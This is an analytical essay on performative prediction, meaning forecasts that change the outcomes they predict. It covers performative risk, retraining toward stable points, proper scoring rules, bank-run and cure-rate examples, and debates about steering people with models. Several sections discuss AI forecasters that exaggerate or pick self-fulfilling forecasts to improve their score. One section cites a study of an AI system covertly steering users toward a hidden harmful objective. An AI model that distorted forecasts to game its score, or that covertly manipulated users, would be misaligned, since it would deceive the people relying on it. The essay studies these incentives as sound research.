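Sometimes the purpose of a forecast is to change behaviour, although the argument so far has treated such changes as a side effect. When drivers use a traffic forecast to avoid the busier of two roads, traffic spreads more evenly, which Tsoy and colleagues describe as intuitively desirable.

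If the goal is to spread traffic, however, moving drivers least is no longer a merit of the optimum. The 58.75% forecast is about 2.6 points below the actual chance that A will be quieter, so fewer drivers switch to A. That makes A more predictably the quieter road and improves the service's score, but the honest 60.8% forecast would spread the traffic slightly better. Tsoy and colleagues also find that when a service updates its forecasts quickly and has a strong influence, minimising performative risk makes traffic swing back and forth between the two roads.

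Collision alerts, which Krueger and colleagues call self-refuting predictions, are a clearer case of predictions changing outcomes for the better. Ignoring this influence would be dangerous, because an alert system's records would show many warnings and few crashes. A designer who refitted the system to those records could conclude that the situations were safe and that it should stop giving warnings.

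Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in American schools. Some districts predict which students are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help. The districts intend the prediction to change the outcome, but that change makes the model harder to train and evaluate. A student who graduates after months of tutoring may look in the data like one who never needed help.

In both cases the designer can avoid the problem with a conditional forecast, such as the risk of a crash if the driver doesn't brake or the chance of graduating without extra help. Kehrenberg and colleagues similarly suggest that banks could predict the risk of default at a given interest rate. A conditional forecast can be true even when people prevent the outcome it warns them about. Under performative risk, a successful warning counts as an error. So these examples are good reasons to take influence into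 account, but they are not reasons to minimise performative risk.

### Three attitudes to influence

The defence fails to distinguish between three ways a forecaster might treat a forecast's influence. The forecaster can ignore it and report what would happen if nobody heard the forecast. They can allow for it by working out what people will do after hearing the forecast and publishing the figure that will then be right. Or they can use it by choosing a figure because of the change it will cause.

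Performative risk can be split into prediction error and uncertainty. A forecaster who allows for the forecast's influence minimises only the error, while one who minimises performative risk also gains by lowering the uncertainty. This is why the optimum in the traffic example is 58.75% rather than 60.8%.

The defence fully justifies allowing for a forecast's influence. The forecaster treats people's reactions as another fact to get right and tells them nothing false. Drivers who change their route do so because they have learned something true about the roads. Deciding to model one's influence may still be a value choice, but it is hard to see how an accurate forecast of this kind manipulates anyone.

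The defence only partly justifies using influence. It works best when several forecasts would each come true if published, because the forecaster could then honestly publish any of them. Miller and colleagues give an example where the average outcome always equals the forecast and the spread of outcomes grows in proportion to the forecast. Every forecast is right on average, so the forecaster has to choose for some other reason, and choosing isn't deceptive.

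But low error is a poor reason to choose a forecast. Forecasting zero for everyone is optimal in that example because it makes every outcome exactly zero. Miller and colleagues mention students who stop studying after hearing that they will probably do badly in an exam. If the outcomes were exam marks, a forecaster could be perfectly accurate by predicting zero for everyone. Likewise, if the event in Perdomo's example were recovery from an illness, the forecaster would get the same score whether 1% or 99% of patients recovered.

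Miller and colleagues accept that the choice of loss has to balance accuracy against the model's other effects, and suggest adding a penalty that depends on the resulting population. A lender could include the average default rate, for instance. Such a penalty doesn't change the outcome of retraining or move the stable points, because on any given population it is the same for every model. A lender who wants the penalty to make a difference has to anticipate how its model will affect borrowers and use that effect.

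A good aim does not make the forecast honest, though. Suppose the agency in the cure-rate example adds a penalty of 0.1 for each patient who fails to recover. Its best forecast rises from 85% to 88.75% and the true recovery rate rises from 74.5% to 75.6%, so the overstatement grows from 10.5 points to 13.1. With a penalty of 0.4, the forecast rises to 100% and the recovery rate to 79%, an overstatement of 21 points. The extra recoveries may be worth having, but the agency would have to defend its figure as a treatment that works because patients believe it, not simply as good prediction.

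## The case for seeking stability instead

The agency in the cure-rate example exaggerates because it gets credit for making patients more predictable. Some researchers would rather remove that credit than argue about whether the exaggeration is justified. They propose that the agency retrain, treating each round of results as fixed facts about patients. It then settles at the stable point of 70%, where its performative risk is slightly higher than at 85% but its forecast is true.

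Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, make this case for AI systems whose only job is to forecast. They think a system that learns this way could be safer than one that maximises its score. Its predictions are honest, and if several honest predictions are available, it doesn't choose between them to serve a goal.

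### Treating the data as given

Let q be the published cure rate and p the true one, as before. If the agency adjusts q while treating p as fixed, the slope of its expected squared error is 2(q − p). When both are 70%, the slope is zero, so the agency keeps its forecast. If it publishes 85%, only 74.5% of patients recover, so the slope is positive and the agency lowers its forecast.

An agency that minimises performative risk also takes into account the effect of q on p. At 70%, the slope of that risk is −0.12, so the agency raises the forecast until it reaches 85%.

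Oesterheld and colleagues describe the honest procedure as using a stop-gradient, a term taken from a software function that makes a training algorithm treat some quantity as a constant. A lot of ordinary machine learning works this way without anyone having planned it. A model makes a prediction, something happens, and the algorithm moves the prediction closer to what happened. It never estimates what would have happened after a different prediction.

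The choice of score doesn't determine which procedure an algorithm follows. If the agency published figures at random, recorded the average squared error of each, and kept the best one, as some reinforcement learning algorithms do, it would arrive at 85%. So the claim that stability is safer is about how a system learns, and someone who knew only that the system's score was squared error couldn't tell whether the claim applied.

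Krueger and colleagues make a related argument that a myopic learner, which optimises only its current score, has no incentive to change people, because the change could improve only its later scores. But they find that an outer training loop can bring the incentive back.

### When retraining converges

Seeking stability by retraining works only if the retraining converges. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it does if the loss is β-smooth and γ-strongly convex and the data distribution's sensitivity to the model, ε, is below γ/β.

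If two models' parameters differ by one unit, the populations they produce differ by at most ε. The distance between two populations is the smallest average distance that individual data points must move to turn one population into the other. When the data move by ε, the slope of the loss changes by at most βε. Because the loss curves upwards by at least γ everywhere, its lowest point then moves by at most βε/γ.

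So two models that were one unit apart before retraining are at most εβ/γ apart afterwards. If ε is below γ/β, this is less than one, and every round of retraining brings the models closer together. They converge to a single stable point, and after k rounds

distance from the stable point ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵏ × starting distance

In the cure-rate example, εβ/γ is 0.3, so each round removes 70% of the remaining gap. An agency that starts with a forecast of 50% is within 0.05 percentage points of the stable forecast after five rounds.

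Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail if any of the three conditions doesn't hold. Strong convexity is easy to overlook because a convex loss is usually enough in ordinary machine learning. Suppose a traffic service uses absolute error, which is convex but has no curvature. Its best forecast is 100% for whichever road is more often the quieter one. If road A is quieter on 51% of evenings when the service recommends B, and on 49% when it recommends A, the service will switch its recommendation every round, forever, even though the recommendation changes those odds by only two percentage points. With squared error, the same service would settle on 50% almost immediately.

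### Convergence without assumptions about people

The condition on sensitivity is a serious restriction, because people's outcomes often jump. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) give the example of Wisconsin public schools, where students whose predictions fall below a cutoff get extra help, and the chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff. With jumps like this, there may be no stable model. Even without jumps, if people react strongly enough, finding a single stable model can be as hard as any problem in the class PPAD, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. Farina and Perdomo credit this result to Anagnostides and colleagues.

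Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems by letting the learner pick at random from several models. A learner's regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model, chosen in hindsight, on the same data. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than T, so that the average regret per round shrinks to zero. They prove that if a learner's regret is sublinear, a random choice among all the models it has deployed becomes stable, meaning that no single model would have a noticeably lower average loss on the data that the random choice produces. Any single model could lower the average loss by at most the regret divided by T.

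The proof is short and needs no assumption about how people respond. Regret compares models on data that the learner's own models produced, so it already treats the data as given. Standard online algorithms keep regret low even against an opponent who picks each data point after seeing the model, and a population that reacts to the model, however erratically, can't cause more regret than that opponent. The rest of the proof shows that sampling noise averages out. If the loss is strongly convex and the learner refits to its whole history, its shortfall shrinks roughly like log(T)/T. With gradient descent, which makes a small adjustment after each data point, the shortfall shrinks like 1/√T even if the loss is only convex.

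One of their examples is essentially the hall that fills whenever the forecast is below half full and otherwise stays empty. A forecaster who retrains only on the previous night will alternate between 0% and 100%. One who publishes the average attendance so far, starting from 0%, will publish 0%, 100%, 50%, 33%, 50%, 40%, 50%, 43% and so on. These forecasts settle near 50%, and the hall is full on about half the nights. No fixed forecast would have had a noticeably lower squared error on that record.

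The mixture of these forecasts is stable, but it isn't honest in any useful sense. Every night the hall is either full or empty, and the forecast is wrong by about 50 points. Anyone who understood the audience could predict which it would be. Farina and Perdomo's definition allows this because it compares the forecaster only with people who publish the same number every night.

Oesterheld and colleagues use a stricter kind of regret, which compares the forecaster with an expert who sees each published forecast and knows how people will respond to it. If the response is continuous and some technical conditions hold, this regret is sublinear exactly when the average prediction error goes to zero. That gives honesty as well as stability. But no forecaster could achieve it for the hall, where every possible forecast is wrong by at least 50 points.

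Farina and Perdomo extend their result to data that depend on every model a firm has ever deployed, as when years of recommended playlists shape what someone likes to listen to. The guarantee holds whatever the playlists do to the listener's taste, so it doesn't rule out any effect on the listener that someone might worry about.

### Honesty under a scoring rule

A less drastic option is to let the forecaster maximise its score but choose a better scoring rule. Squared error is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that when forecasts have no influence on the outcome, a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting exactly what it believes. There are many such rules, and perhaps one of them would keep forecasters honest even when their forecasts do influence the outcome.

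Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper scoring rule always gives the best score to a forecast that will be accurate once published. For any such rule, and any forecast that gives every outcome some chance, people could respond in such a way that only this forecast would be accurate once published, yet the forecaster would score better by publishing a different one.

To see why, suppose people are so suggestible that every forecast comes true. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, some other forecast always scores higher than the one we started with. Now suppose people are slightly less suggestible, so that the outcome is always pulled slightly from the published forecast back toward the original. Only the original forecast now comes true, but if this pull is weak enough, the other forecast still scores higher, even though it is now slightly false.

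This is also the normal case. If the response to a forecast is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth responses, then with probability one no forecast is both optimal and true unless it expresses certainty.

They also limit how large the lie can be. For squared error with two outcomes, the limit is

|published rate − true rate| ≤ α × |published rate − ½|

where α is again the strength of the influence. For the agency that publishes 85%, this gives 0.3 × 35 = 10.5 points. That is exactly how much it exaggerates, so the agency lies as much as the limit allows. With five outcomes the limit is usually loose. In 948 simulated cases with randomly generated responses, the average distance between the published probabilities and the true ones was 0.10, and half the cases fell between about 0.04 and 0.14. The responses were random matrices, so these numbers show that sizeable errors are common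 in the model, but they aren't estimates of how far real forecasts would be off.

With two outcomes, a different scoring rule can make the lie as small as we like. Consider the curve that shows how much an honest forecaster expects to earn at each probability. The forecaster gains more from moving people where the curve is steep and loses more from misreporting where it bends sharply, so the size of the lie depends on the slope divided by the curvature. For an exponential curve eᴷᵖ, this ratio is 1/K everywhere. With K = 30, the agency would exaggerate by 0.3/30, or one percentage point. It would publish 71.4%, and 70.4% of patients would recover.

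The drawback is that the stakes become very uneven. With K = 30, the agency loses about 8,100 times as much from the same small mistake when the true rate is 80% as when it is 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this kind of guarantee has the same defect, and that it gets exponentially worse as the permitted lie shrinks. They point out that a human expert would have to be paid millions of dollars for accuracy near some probabilities and a few cents near others. An AI system trained this way might predict badly wherever the stakes were low.

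With three or more outcomes, even this remedy fails. When a forecast's influence is weak, every rule still allows responses for which the best-scoring forecast is wrong by an amount at least proportional to that influence. This is because a forecaster can now misstate how the chance is divided among the less likely outcomes. In an election with three candidates, for example, misstating the relative chances of the two who are behind might send voters to the leader, which would make the result easier to predict. A rule can penalise some of these misstatements heavily, but the proof shows that there are always others it penalises only lightly.

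The best argument for seeking stability is that, under any strictly proper scoring rule, a forecast is stable if and only if it comes true, however many outcomes there are. A forecaster who treats the outcome as given and reaches a stable point is therefore honest, even in cases where no scoring rule could guarantee honesty. Oesterheld and colleagues admit that they take a simple view of safety, in which incentives to be honest are good and all other incentives are a problem.

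### Two honest forecasts of a bank run

An honest forecaster still has to choose what to publish when more than one forecast would come true if published. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. The higher the published probability of a run, the more readers withdraw their money, and the more likely a run becomes.

Suppose that readers respond as in this table, with straight lines between the rows:

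| Published chance of a run | True chance | Expected squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 20% | 0.2000 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.2400 |
| 60% | 50% | 0.2600 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.2100 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.1000 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.0475 |
| 100% | 96.7% | 0.0333 |

Forecasts of 40%, 70% and 95% would each prove accurate if published. If the newspaper chose the one with the lowest expected squared error, it would publish 95%, because a nearly certain run is easier to predict than one with a 40% chance. If it didn't have to be honest, it could reduce its error further by announcing that a run was certain. In either case the bank would almost certainly fail, even though the newspaper could have honestly forecast 40%.

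Other scoring rules don't remove the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues show that when several forecasts would come true, every strictly proper rule favours one at the edge of the set, which with two outcomes means the lowest or the highest. In their own version of the example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would come true. The squared error is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so an honest newspaper that cared only about accuracy would be indifferent between a bank that is probably safe and one that will probably fail. By the same formula, a newspaper willing to exaggerate would announce that a run was certain, and the probability of a run would then be 94.6%.

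A newspaper that retrains doesn't compare these forecasts. In the table's example, if it starts at 69%, it publishes 68%, 66%, 62%, 54%, 47% and so on, down to 40%. If it starts at 71%, it publishes 72%, 74%, 78%, 86%, 92% and so on, up to 95%. The convergence theorem doesn't apply here, because between 60% and 80% the true chance changes by twice as much as the forecast does. A forecast of 70% would come true, but retraining moves forecasts on either side away from it.

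So the newspaper's final forecast depends on its first one. This is some improvement, since a newspaper that retrains causes a run only if it starts above 70%, while one that searched the whole range for the most accurate forecast would cause a run wherever it started. But a two-point difference in an early forecast, perhaps because of a rumour that week, could decide whether the bank survives. Oesterheld and colleagues see it as an advantage that the outcome depends on such accidents rather than on a goal. That is an advantage only if pursuing the goal would have led to a worse outcome than the accidents. If the two honest forecasts had been 5% and 60%, for example, choosing the more accurate one would have saved the bank.

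Random variation may also push forecasts towards predictable outcomes, even when nothing rewards predictability. Suppose the newspaper publishes one figure for twenty similar banks, whose runs are independent, and then refits it to the share that suffered a run. At 40%, the chance that a single unlucky round will push the forecast above 70% is about 1 in 600. At 95%, the chance that a lucky round will bring it below 70% is only about 1 in 30,000, even though 95% is closer to 70% than 40% is. Results vary less when a run is nearly certain, so over many rounds the forecast would stay near 95% most of the time.

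Oesterheld and colleagues suggest using such a forecaster only where exactly one forecast would come true and that forecast is acceptable. Deposit insurance might achieve this for banks by giving readers less reason to react to a forecast. But this approach requires studying how people respond to forecasts, and retraining was appealing partly because it worked without that knowledge.

### What a stable forecast leaves alone

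A newspaper that has settled on a forecast of 95% will see runs at 95% of the banks it writes about, and nothing in its records will suggest that 40% was possible. A harmful model can therefore be stable, which is why Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's comparison between stable points and echo chambers matters in practice.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* describes hospitals that use models to predict whether a patient will die. A high predicted chance of death can lead doctors to replace life-saving treatment with supportive care, and the patient then dies. Suppose a model gives a group of patients little chance of survival. Their doctors withdraw treatment and 95% of them die, but half would have lived with treatment. The model would look accurate in the hospital's records because nobody in the group was treated, and retraining would leave it unchanged. To discover the mistake, doctors would have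 to treat some of these patients despite the forecast, or use data from a hospital without the model.

Updates neither rewarded nor penalised this model for causing deaths. Krueger and colleagues warn that having no incentive to change people is different from having an incentive to keep them as they are. They often prefer the first, because a system shouldn't try to stop people from changing for good reasons. The traffic example supports this preference, because a service with an incentive to keep drivers where they were would have published a false forecast. But people who want protection from a forecaster's influence won't get it from a learner that has no incentive either to influence them or to avoid doing so.

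The link between stability and honesty also depends on the forecaster being free to publish any probability for each case. If the model is too simple to allow this, a stable model is only the best fit among those available, and it may not describe anyone accurately.

Suppose the drug agency has to publish one cure rate for two equally common kinds of patient. Without the forecast's influence, 90% of one kind and 50% of the other would recover. As before, each group's true rate moves three tenths of the way towards the published figure. If the agency publishes 70%, then 84% of the stronger patients and 56% of the weaker ones recover. The average is 70%, so no other single figure would fit these results better, and the forecast is stable. But it is wrong by 14 points for both groups, and it leads to 60 fewer recoveries in every thousand stronger patients. If the agency could publish a separate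 figure for each kind, it could announce 90% and 50%, and both forecasts would come true without changing anyone's chance of recovery.

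## The case that openness, consent and mandate decide

Another view is that a forecaster's right to change people depends on whether they know what the forecaster is doing, whether they have agreed to it, and whether changing them is the forecaster's job. Philosophers of science developed this view while arguing about models of the Covid-19 pandemic. Accuracy alone doesn't settle the question, since a newspaper can ruin a bank by truthfully forecasting a 95% chance of a run, and a drug agency can help more patients recover by publishing a false cure rate of 85%.

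### A model that changed an epidemic

In March 2020 a team at Imperial College London published projections of how many intensive-care beds Britain would need. One graph showed that demand would far exceed supply even with the existing measures. The government drastically changed its strategy the same day and adopted almost all of the team's recommendations over the following days. In *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* (2021), van Basshuysen, White and colleagues argue that the model influenced the government's scientific advisers, then its policy, and perhaps also the public directly. They call the direct effect on the public more speculative, although people in many places reduced their contacts before any rule required it.

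A model that helps to prevent a disaster can look too pessimistic afterwards. Van Basshuysen and colleagues compare it to a doctor who warns a patient that he will probably die of a heart attack within ten years if he goes on smoking, drinking and taking little exercise. If the patient changes his habits and lives, nobody thinks less of the doctor. They conclude that reviewers should judge a model by its effects as well as its accuracy, but only afterwards. They reject "wishful modelling", in which modellers build, select or publish a model because of the effect they expect it to have.

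Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard objected in a 2022 reply that changing behaviour "is never a legitimate purpose for a model". *Performative Paternalism* (Ortmann 2025) discusses their reply at length. Winsberg gives the main reason in an essay on pandemic modelling. Staying at home has drawbacks, and people need accurate projections to decide whether the benefits outweigh them. A modeller who exaggerates the danger to keep people at home has already assumed that they should stay there, so nobody can use the model to find out whether they should.

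The 85% cure rate causes the same problem for patients. Suppose an operation cures 80% of them, whatever they believe. Patients who compare the two figures will choose the drug, and 74.5% will recover. That is 55 fewer recoveries for every thousand who would otherwise have had the operation. Among patients who can't have surgery, the exaggeration produces 45 more recoveries per thousand. If more than 45% of the people taking the drug have given up the operation for it, the exaggeration reduces total recoveries. The agency's score doesn't reflect this loss, because it covers only patients who take the drug.

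In 2023, Donal Khosrowi, a co-author of the 2021 paper, proposed a further rule, which he calls orthogonality. According to Ortmann, it requires modellers to make choices they would still make if they changed their minds about which social outcome was desirable. Someone who wants a strict lockdown and someone who opposes one should therefore build the same model.

### Testing the rules on the cure rate

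An agency that minimises performative risk satisfies Khosrowi's rule. It publishes 85% whether it wants patients to recover, wants them to stay ill or doesn't care, because the figure depends only on its expected error. A newspaper breaks the rule if it publishes a 40% chance of a bank run instead of 95% because it would like the bank to survive, even though either forecast would be true. So the rule on its own permits a false forecast but forbids choosing between true ones out of concern for the people affected. Khosrowi presumably means it to supplement a duty to be accurate. The rule would also forbid an agency from adopting performative risk as its objective in order to raise cure rates.

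The ban on wishful modelling does better, since minimising performative risk means choosing a forecast in advance for the change it will cause. But the ban is hard to keep if models get credit for such changes afterwards. If reviewers praise an agency for this year's extra recoveries, the agency has a reason to exaggerate next year. For an algorithm that learns by trial and error, rewarding a forecast's effects afterwards hardly differs from choosing forecasts for their effects in advance, because the algorithm repeats whatever scored well before.

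Ortmann objects to the restriction on other grounds. He says a purpose concerns the future, so nobody can now have the goal that last year's model changed people. If the restriction only means that scientists should aim for accuracy and review the effects later, then a scientist who expects an effect has to pretend not to. He also points out that the doctor is a poor example of someone whose effects we should judge only afterwards, since she chooses her warning partly because it may persuade the patient to change.

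Winsberg and Harvard's "never" also faces a counterexample. Van Basshuysen (2023), in *Austinian model evaluation*, describes economists who design auctions, school admissions and systems for matching organ donors with recipients. To change what people do, these economists use models to write rules under which people do best by revealing what they really want. He concludes that people should object to illegitimate means of changing behaviour, not to the aim of changing it.

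Much of this disagreement is about definitions, as Ortmann notes. If a conditional warning such as the doctor's counts as steering people with a prediction, steering is often obviously legitimate. If it doesn't, most of the steering that remains looks like lying, which neither side openly defends. Winsberg and Harvard separate forecasts of what will happen from projections of what would happen under a given choice, and want modellers to supply accurate projections. Van Basshuysen and colleagues themselves accept that a projection doesn't become inaccurate when people respond to it by choosing differently.

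### Four wrongs

Ortmann finds four separate wrongs in the objections to steering people with models. He calls them act obfuscation, act appropriation, target obfuscation and target outcome. The table gives them plainer names and applies them to the 85% forecast.

| Wrong | What the forecaster does | The 85% cure rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hiding the act | Steers people while appearing only to inform them | The agency presents a figure chosen for its effect as if it were a finding |
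| Usurping a role | Makes a decision that belongs to someone else | Nobody asked the agency to treat patients by raising their hopes |
| Misrepresenting the target | Gives a false or incomplete picture of the subject | Only 74.5% of patients recover |
| Imposing an outcome | Causes a result that some of those affected may reject | Most patients would welcome more recoveries, but some give up a better treatment |

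A forecaster can commit some of these wrongs without the others. Suppose a health ministry authorised the agency to exaggerate. The agency would no longer be usurping a role, but patients would still see a false figure. Likewise, a navigation app's accurate forecast can send drivers down a side road whose residents may never have agreed to the traffic.

A true number can also be presented misleadingly. If a newspaper reports a 95% chance of a bank run as though the run were coming anyway, it hides that its report is one of the causes. Ortmann considers it deceitful to present a self-fulfilling prophecy as something nobody can change. By this standard, an honest forecaster should also tell readers when a different figure would have come true if published instead.

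In the cases that Ortmann considers unproblematic, the forecaster commits none of the four wrongs. A doctor openly tries to change a patient's habits, with the patient's consent. Economists who design an auction have a mandate from the government, and the bidders know that people wrote the rules. Khosrowi's example of a central bank is similar, because part of the bank's job is to influence how much inflation people expect. The bank can also use interest rates to help make its forecast come true, so being open about its aim may make the forecast more credible.

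### False forecasts that help

Ortmann calls the four wrongs together performative paternalism. He defines paternalism as making decisions for other people, without their consent, to improve their well-being. People sometimes excuse a paternalist who tells a helpful lie, and the 85% forecast might seem defensible for the same reason.

But an agency that minimises performative risk isn't a paternalist by this definition, because it aims to reduce its own error and would just as readily understate a drug that cured fewer than half of patients. An agency that added a penalty to its objective for each patient who stayed ill would be closer to a paternalist, since it would care about recovery.

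A better example of a helpful falsehood is an exaggerated warning to people who discount warnings. Van Basshuysen, in *Performative Power in Science*, accepts that such a warning may sometimes have better consequences than an accurate one, because people can be slow to react. Suppose a town has a 20% chance of flooding and its residents would want to leave if the chance were above 15%, but they halve any risk that officials announce. If officials announce 20%, the residents expect 10% and stay. If officials announce 40%, the residents expect 20%, which is correct, and they leave.

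Here a false announcement produces a true belief, and people do what they would have wanted to do if they had known the facts. That makes the announcement much easier to defend than the 85% cure rate, which leaves patients with a false belief. However, officials need to know how far residents discount their warnings and how much risk they would accept. Residents who take the announcement at face value will expect twice the real danger. If residents learn that officials double the figures, they may discount the next warning even more.

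Something like this may have happened even with projections that were not deliberately exaggerated. Van Basshuysen and colleagues raise the possibility that scepticism about the Imperial College projections made the British government more reluctant to order a short lockdown in autumn 2020, when its scientific advisers were urging one.

Van Basshuysen thinks the real danger is influence that exceeds the quality of the science behind it. His example is a 2010 paper by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, which linked public debt above 90% of national income to negative growth. Governments cited it to justify austerity before other researchers found a spreadsheet error and several flaws in its methods. He proposes breaking up such concentrations of influence, for example by letting other disciplines be heard. This fits Hardt and colleagues' finding that an agency that shares its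 audience with many others has little reason to exaggerate. But competition between forecasters wouldn't help if they all made the same mistake, a situation van Basshuysen calls a tyranny of the majority.

### Trying to avoid the choice

Ortmann raises four objections to avoiding these questions through endogenisation, the economists' term for including people's reactions in the model. Modellers may lack the data. The resulting model may be too complicated to be useful. Its forecasts may change people in ways it leaves out, so that it needs one correction after another. Finally, as Khosrowi also argued, choosing to include the reactions is itself a choice between social outcomes.

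The third objection is a version of Morgenstern's worry, and Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem partly answers it. When people's response to a forecast is continuous, the objection applies only if the forecaster doesn't know that response well enough, so it depends on the first objection, about missing data.

The last objection is strongest when more than one forecast would come true. In the bank example, forecasts of 40%, 70% and 95% all take readers' reactions into account, so endogenisation doesn't determine which one the newspaper should publish. The drug agency has only one honest figure, but it still has to decide whether honesty matters more than 45 extra recoveries per thousand patients. Ortmann is right that this is a value judgement, but patients can understand and agree to it in advance, because a policy of publishing accurate figures still works when everyone knows about it.

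Projections might also avoid the problem. Ortmann imagines an economist who correctly says that a bank run will follow if 10% of customers withdraw their money. No single customer decides whether that happens, so each has to guess what the others will do. If the economist keeps repeating the warning, customers may become so nervous that withdrawals by 5% are enough to start a run. Publishing the projection would then have made it false.

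This example shows that projections aren't always safe, but it depends on publicity changing the threshold itself. The doctor's warning doesn't change how dangerous smoking is. Ortmann accepts this difference but leaves open which case the pandemic models resemble more closely.

Scientists who want to change behaviour can also say so. Van Basshuysen and colleagues, following the philosopher Jonathan Birch, describe how Britain's scientific advisers changed their advice in March 2020. At first the advisers listed measures without recommending a goal. They then endorsed the goal of slowing the epidemic but left the choice of measures open, and by 18 March they were recommending that schools close. Birch thinks such direct advice is acceptable in a fast-moving crisis. It may go beyond an adviser's usual role, but the public can see that it is advice and can dispute it without distrusting the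 projections.

### The climate case

Ortmann argues that steering is sometimes unavoidable, and his main example is climate policy. In a tragedy of the commons, each country gains by continuing to emit greenhouse gases whatever the others do, so they all end up worse off. In 2014 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change expressed high confidence that climate change is such a problem. Matthew Kopec argued in 2017 that the model may be partly self-fulfilling, because governments that believe it will see no point in cutting emissions.

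Ortmann and Walter Veit responded in 2023 that, if so, scholars have reason to use more hopeful models. In some, cooperation grows as countries deal with each other repeatedly. Others include benefits a country gets from cutting its own emissions, such as cheaper energy and less dependence on oil exporters. They think the evidence doesn't determine which model is right, so scholars may consider how using each one would affect international cooperation.

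Ortmann turns this into a general argument. Once a model is changing what it describes, a scientist can keep using it, say nothing or replace it. All three affect people who haven't consented, so all three are paternalistic. The scientist has to do one of them, so at least one must be justified. Ortmann concludes that performative paternalism is justified in such cases.

The argument stretches his own definition of paternalism, because a scientist who keeps a model for its simplicity isn't trying to improve anyone's well-being. If every option is paternalistic, including silence, then paternalism is no longer a reason to reject any particular one. We still have to ask which of the four wrongs each option involves.

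The climate case and the cure-rate case differ on that question. The climate scholars choose between models that the evidence leaves open, whereas the drug agency can work out that 85% is false. So the argument supports a newspaper that publishes 40% instead of 95% when either would come true, but not the agency. The argument also assumes that the pessimistic model discourages cooperation. Kopec's reasons for thinking so are that the model is simple, seems to explain a lot and has scientific approval. These reasons make the effect plausible but don't show how large it is.

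Ortmann considers whether scientists could simply disclose the effect, but he thinks a short summary for policymakers has no room for an elaborate explanation. However, it might be enough to include one sentence saying that the pessimistic result depends partly on what governments expect each other to do.

### Hidden influence and open pressure

Disclosure matters even more if manipulation is hidden by definition. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that manipulation is hidden influence, which undermines people's ability to decide for themselves. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines an AI system as manipulative if it covertly steers a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective the user can't see.

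The 85% forecast fits this description. Patients may know that hope can help them recover, but they don't know that the agency inflated the figure to make their recovery more predictable. Under this definition, a true forecast can also be manipulative. The doctor with perfectly suggestible patients tells them the truth when he announces a 100% cure rate, but they don't know that a forecast of 50% would also have come true. It is less clear whether an algorithm can hide a purpose, because it may not have one.

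An influence can go unnoticed without being manipulative. Drivers may not realise that a navigation service has already allowed for their reactions when it says road A has a 60.8% chance of being quieter. Finding out would give them no reason to change their route, because the forecast is accurate. Auctions still work when bidders understand the rules, and a doctor's warning still works when the patient knows why the doctor gave it. But if patients understood how the agency arrived at 85%, they would stop believing that figure.

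This suggests testing whether the influence would still work if people understood it. The test detects deception well but misses open manipulation. Robert Noggle's encyclopedia article on the ethics of manipulation discusses guilt trips, which can work even when the target sees exactly what is happening. A son may know that his mother is trying to make him feel guilty about not visiting, and visit anyway.

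Forecasts can apply this kind of pressure too. Suppose a political campaign tells a man that he has a 30% chance of voting, that his neighbours average 80%, and that it is telling him this to make him ashamed. Everything it says could be true, and it has hidden nothing. If this is manipulation, then openness isn't enough to make influence acceptable. Critics of the hidden-influence account can say that this forecast is wrong because of the pressure, and the 85% forecast because of the trickery.

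### What disclosure would do

The effect of disclosure depends on how well patients understand it. Suppose the agency explains that it chose the 85% forecast to make outcomes more predictable, and that only 74.5% of patients recover when they believe that forecast. Once patients expect 74.5%, that figure is no longer true. Patients who kept correcting their expectations would end up at 70%, as an agency that retrains does.

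The agency could instead publish the whole relationship between expectation and recovery, the kind of projection Winsberg and Harvard favour. Careful readers could then work out the stable forecast for themselves.

Most people wouldn't do this calculation, but even a simple disclosure can weaken an influence considerably. Smith and colleagues had 488 people ask an AI system for advice while it pursued a harmful hidden objective. Some saw labels and explanations that identified its tactics and objective. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards that objective than the beliefs of people who saw none.

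Suppose, for illustration, that disclosure weakened the influence of the cure-rate forecast by the same proportion. Its strength, α, would fall from 0.3 to 0.066. If the agency still published 85%, about 71% of patients would recover, which is 10 extra recoveries per thousand instead of 45. Its expected error would be 0.226, compared with 0.210 for an honest forecast. Under the formulas of Tsoy and colleagues, its best forecast would be about 71.5%, with 70.1% of patients recovering, so the overstatement would shrink from 10.5 points to 1.4. Disclosure would therefore remove most of the agency's reason to exaggerate and most of the effect on patients.

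The experiment is only a rough guide to this case, because its participants were talking to a system that was trying to harm them. Patients might be more forgiving of a health agency that wanted them to recover. Smith and colleagues also cite earlier research in which disclosure backfired because people gave biased advice too much weight or felt more pressure to follow it.

The form of the disclosure also matters. In a pilot study with 12 people, participants noticed short labels attached to the system's messages but rarely used a detailed panel beside the conversation. So if an agency explained its method in a technical appendix, it would be formally open, but patients might still believe 85%, and the agency would then have as much reason to exaggerate as before.

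Consent has a similar problem. Patients might agree that the agency should exaggerate, but if they knew its rule, they could undo the exaggeration. With α at 0.3, the agency publishes a figure 1.75 times as far from 50% as the rate without any influence. A patient who knows this can convert a published 85% back to 70%. For the exaggeration to work, patients have to agree to it without knowing how large it is or when it happens.

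People can consent to being less well informed. Volunteers in a blinded drug trial, for example, agree not to know whether they are getting the drug or a placebo. Patients could similarly let their doctors be more hopeful than the evidence supports, and a doctor can ask each patient separately. But a published cure rate also reaches people nobody has asked, and Ortmann thinks it is usually impossible to get consent from everyone a model affects.

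The public could decide collectively instead. In *Scientific Models and Decision-Making*, Winsberg and Harvard suggest public participation as one way to handle value judgements in modelling. A vote could give the agency a mandate to exaggerate and would make the policy public. But people who voted against it would see the same exaggerated figures as everyone else, and would need to find accurate ones elsewhere to decide whether to take the drug.

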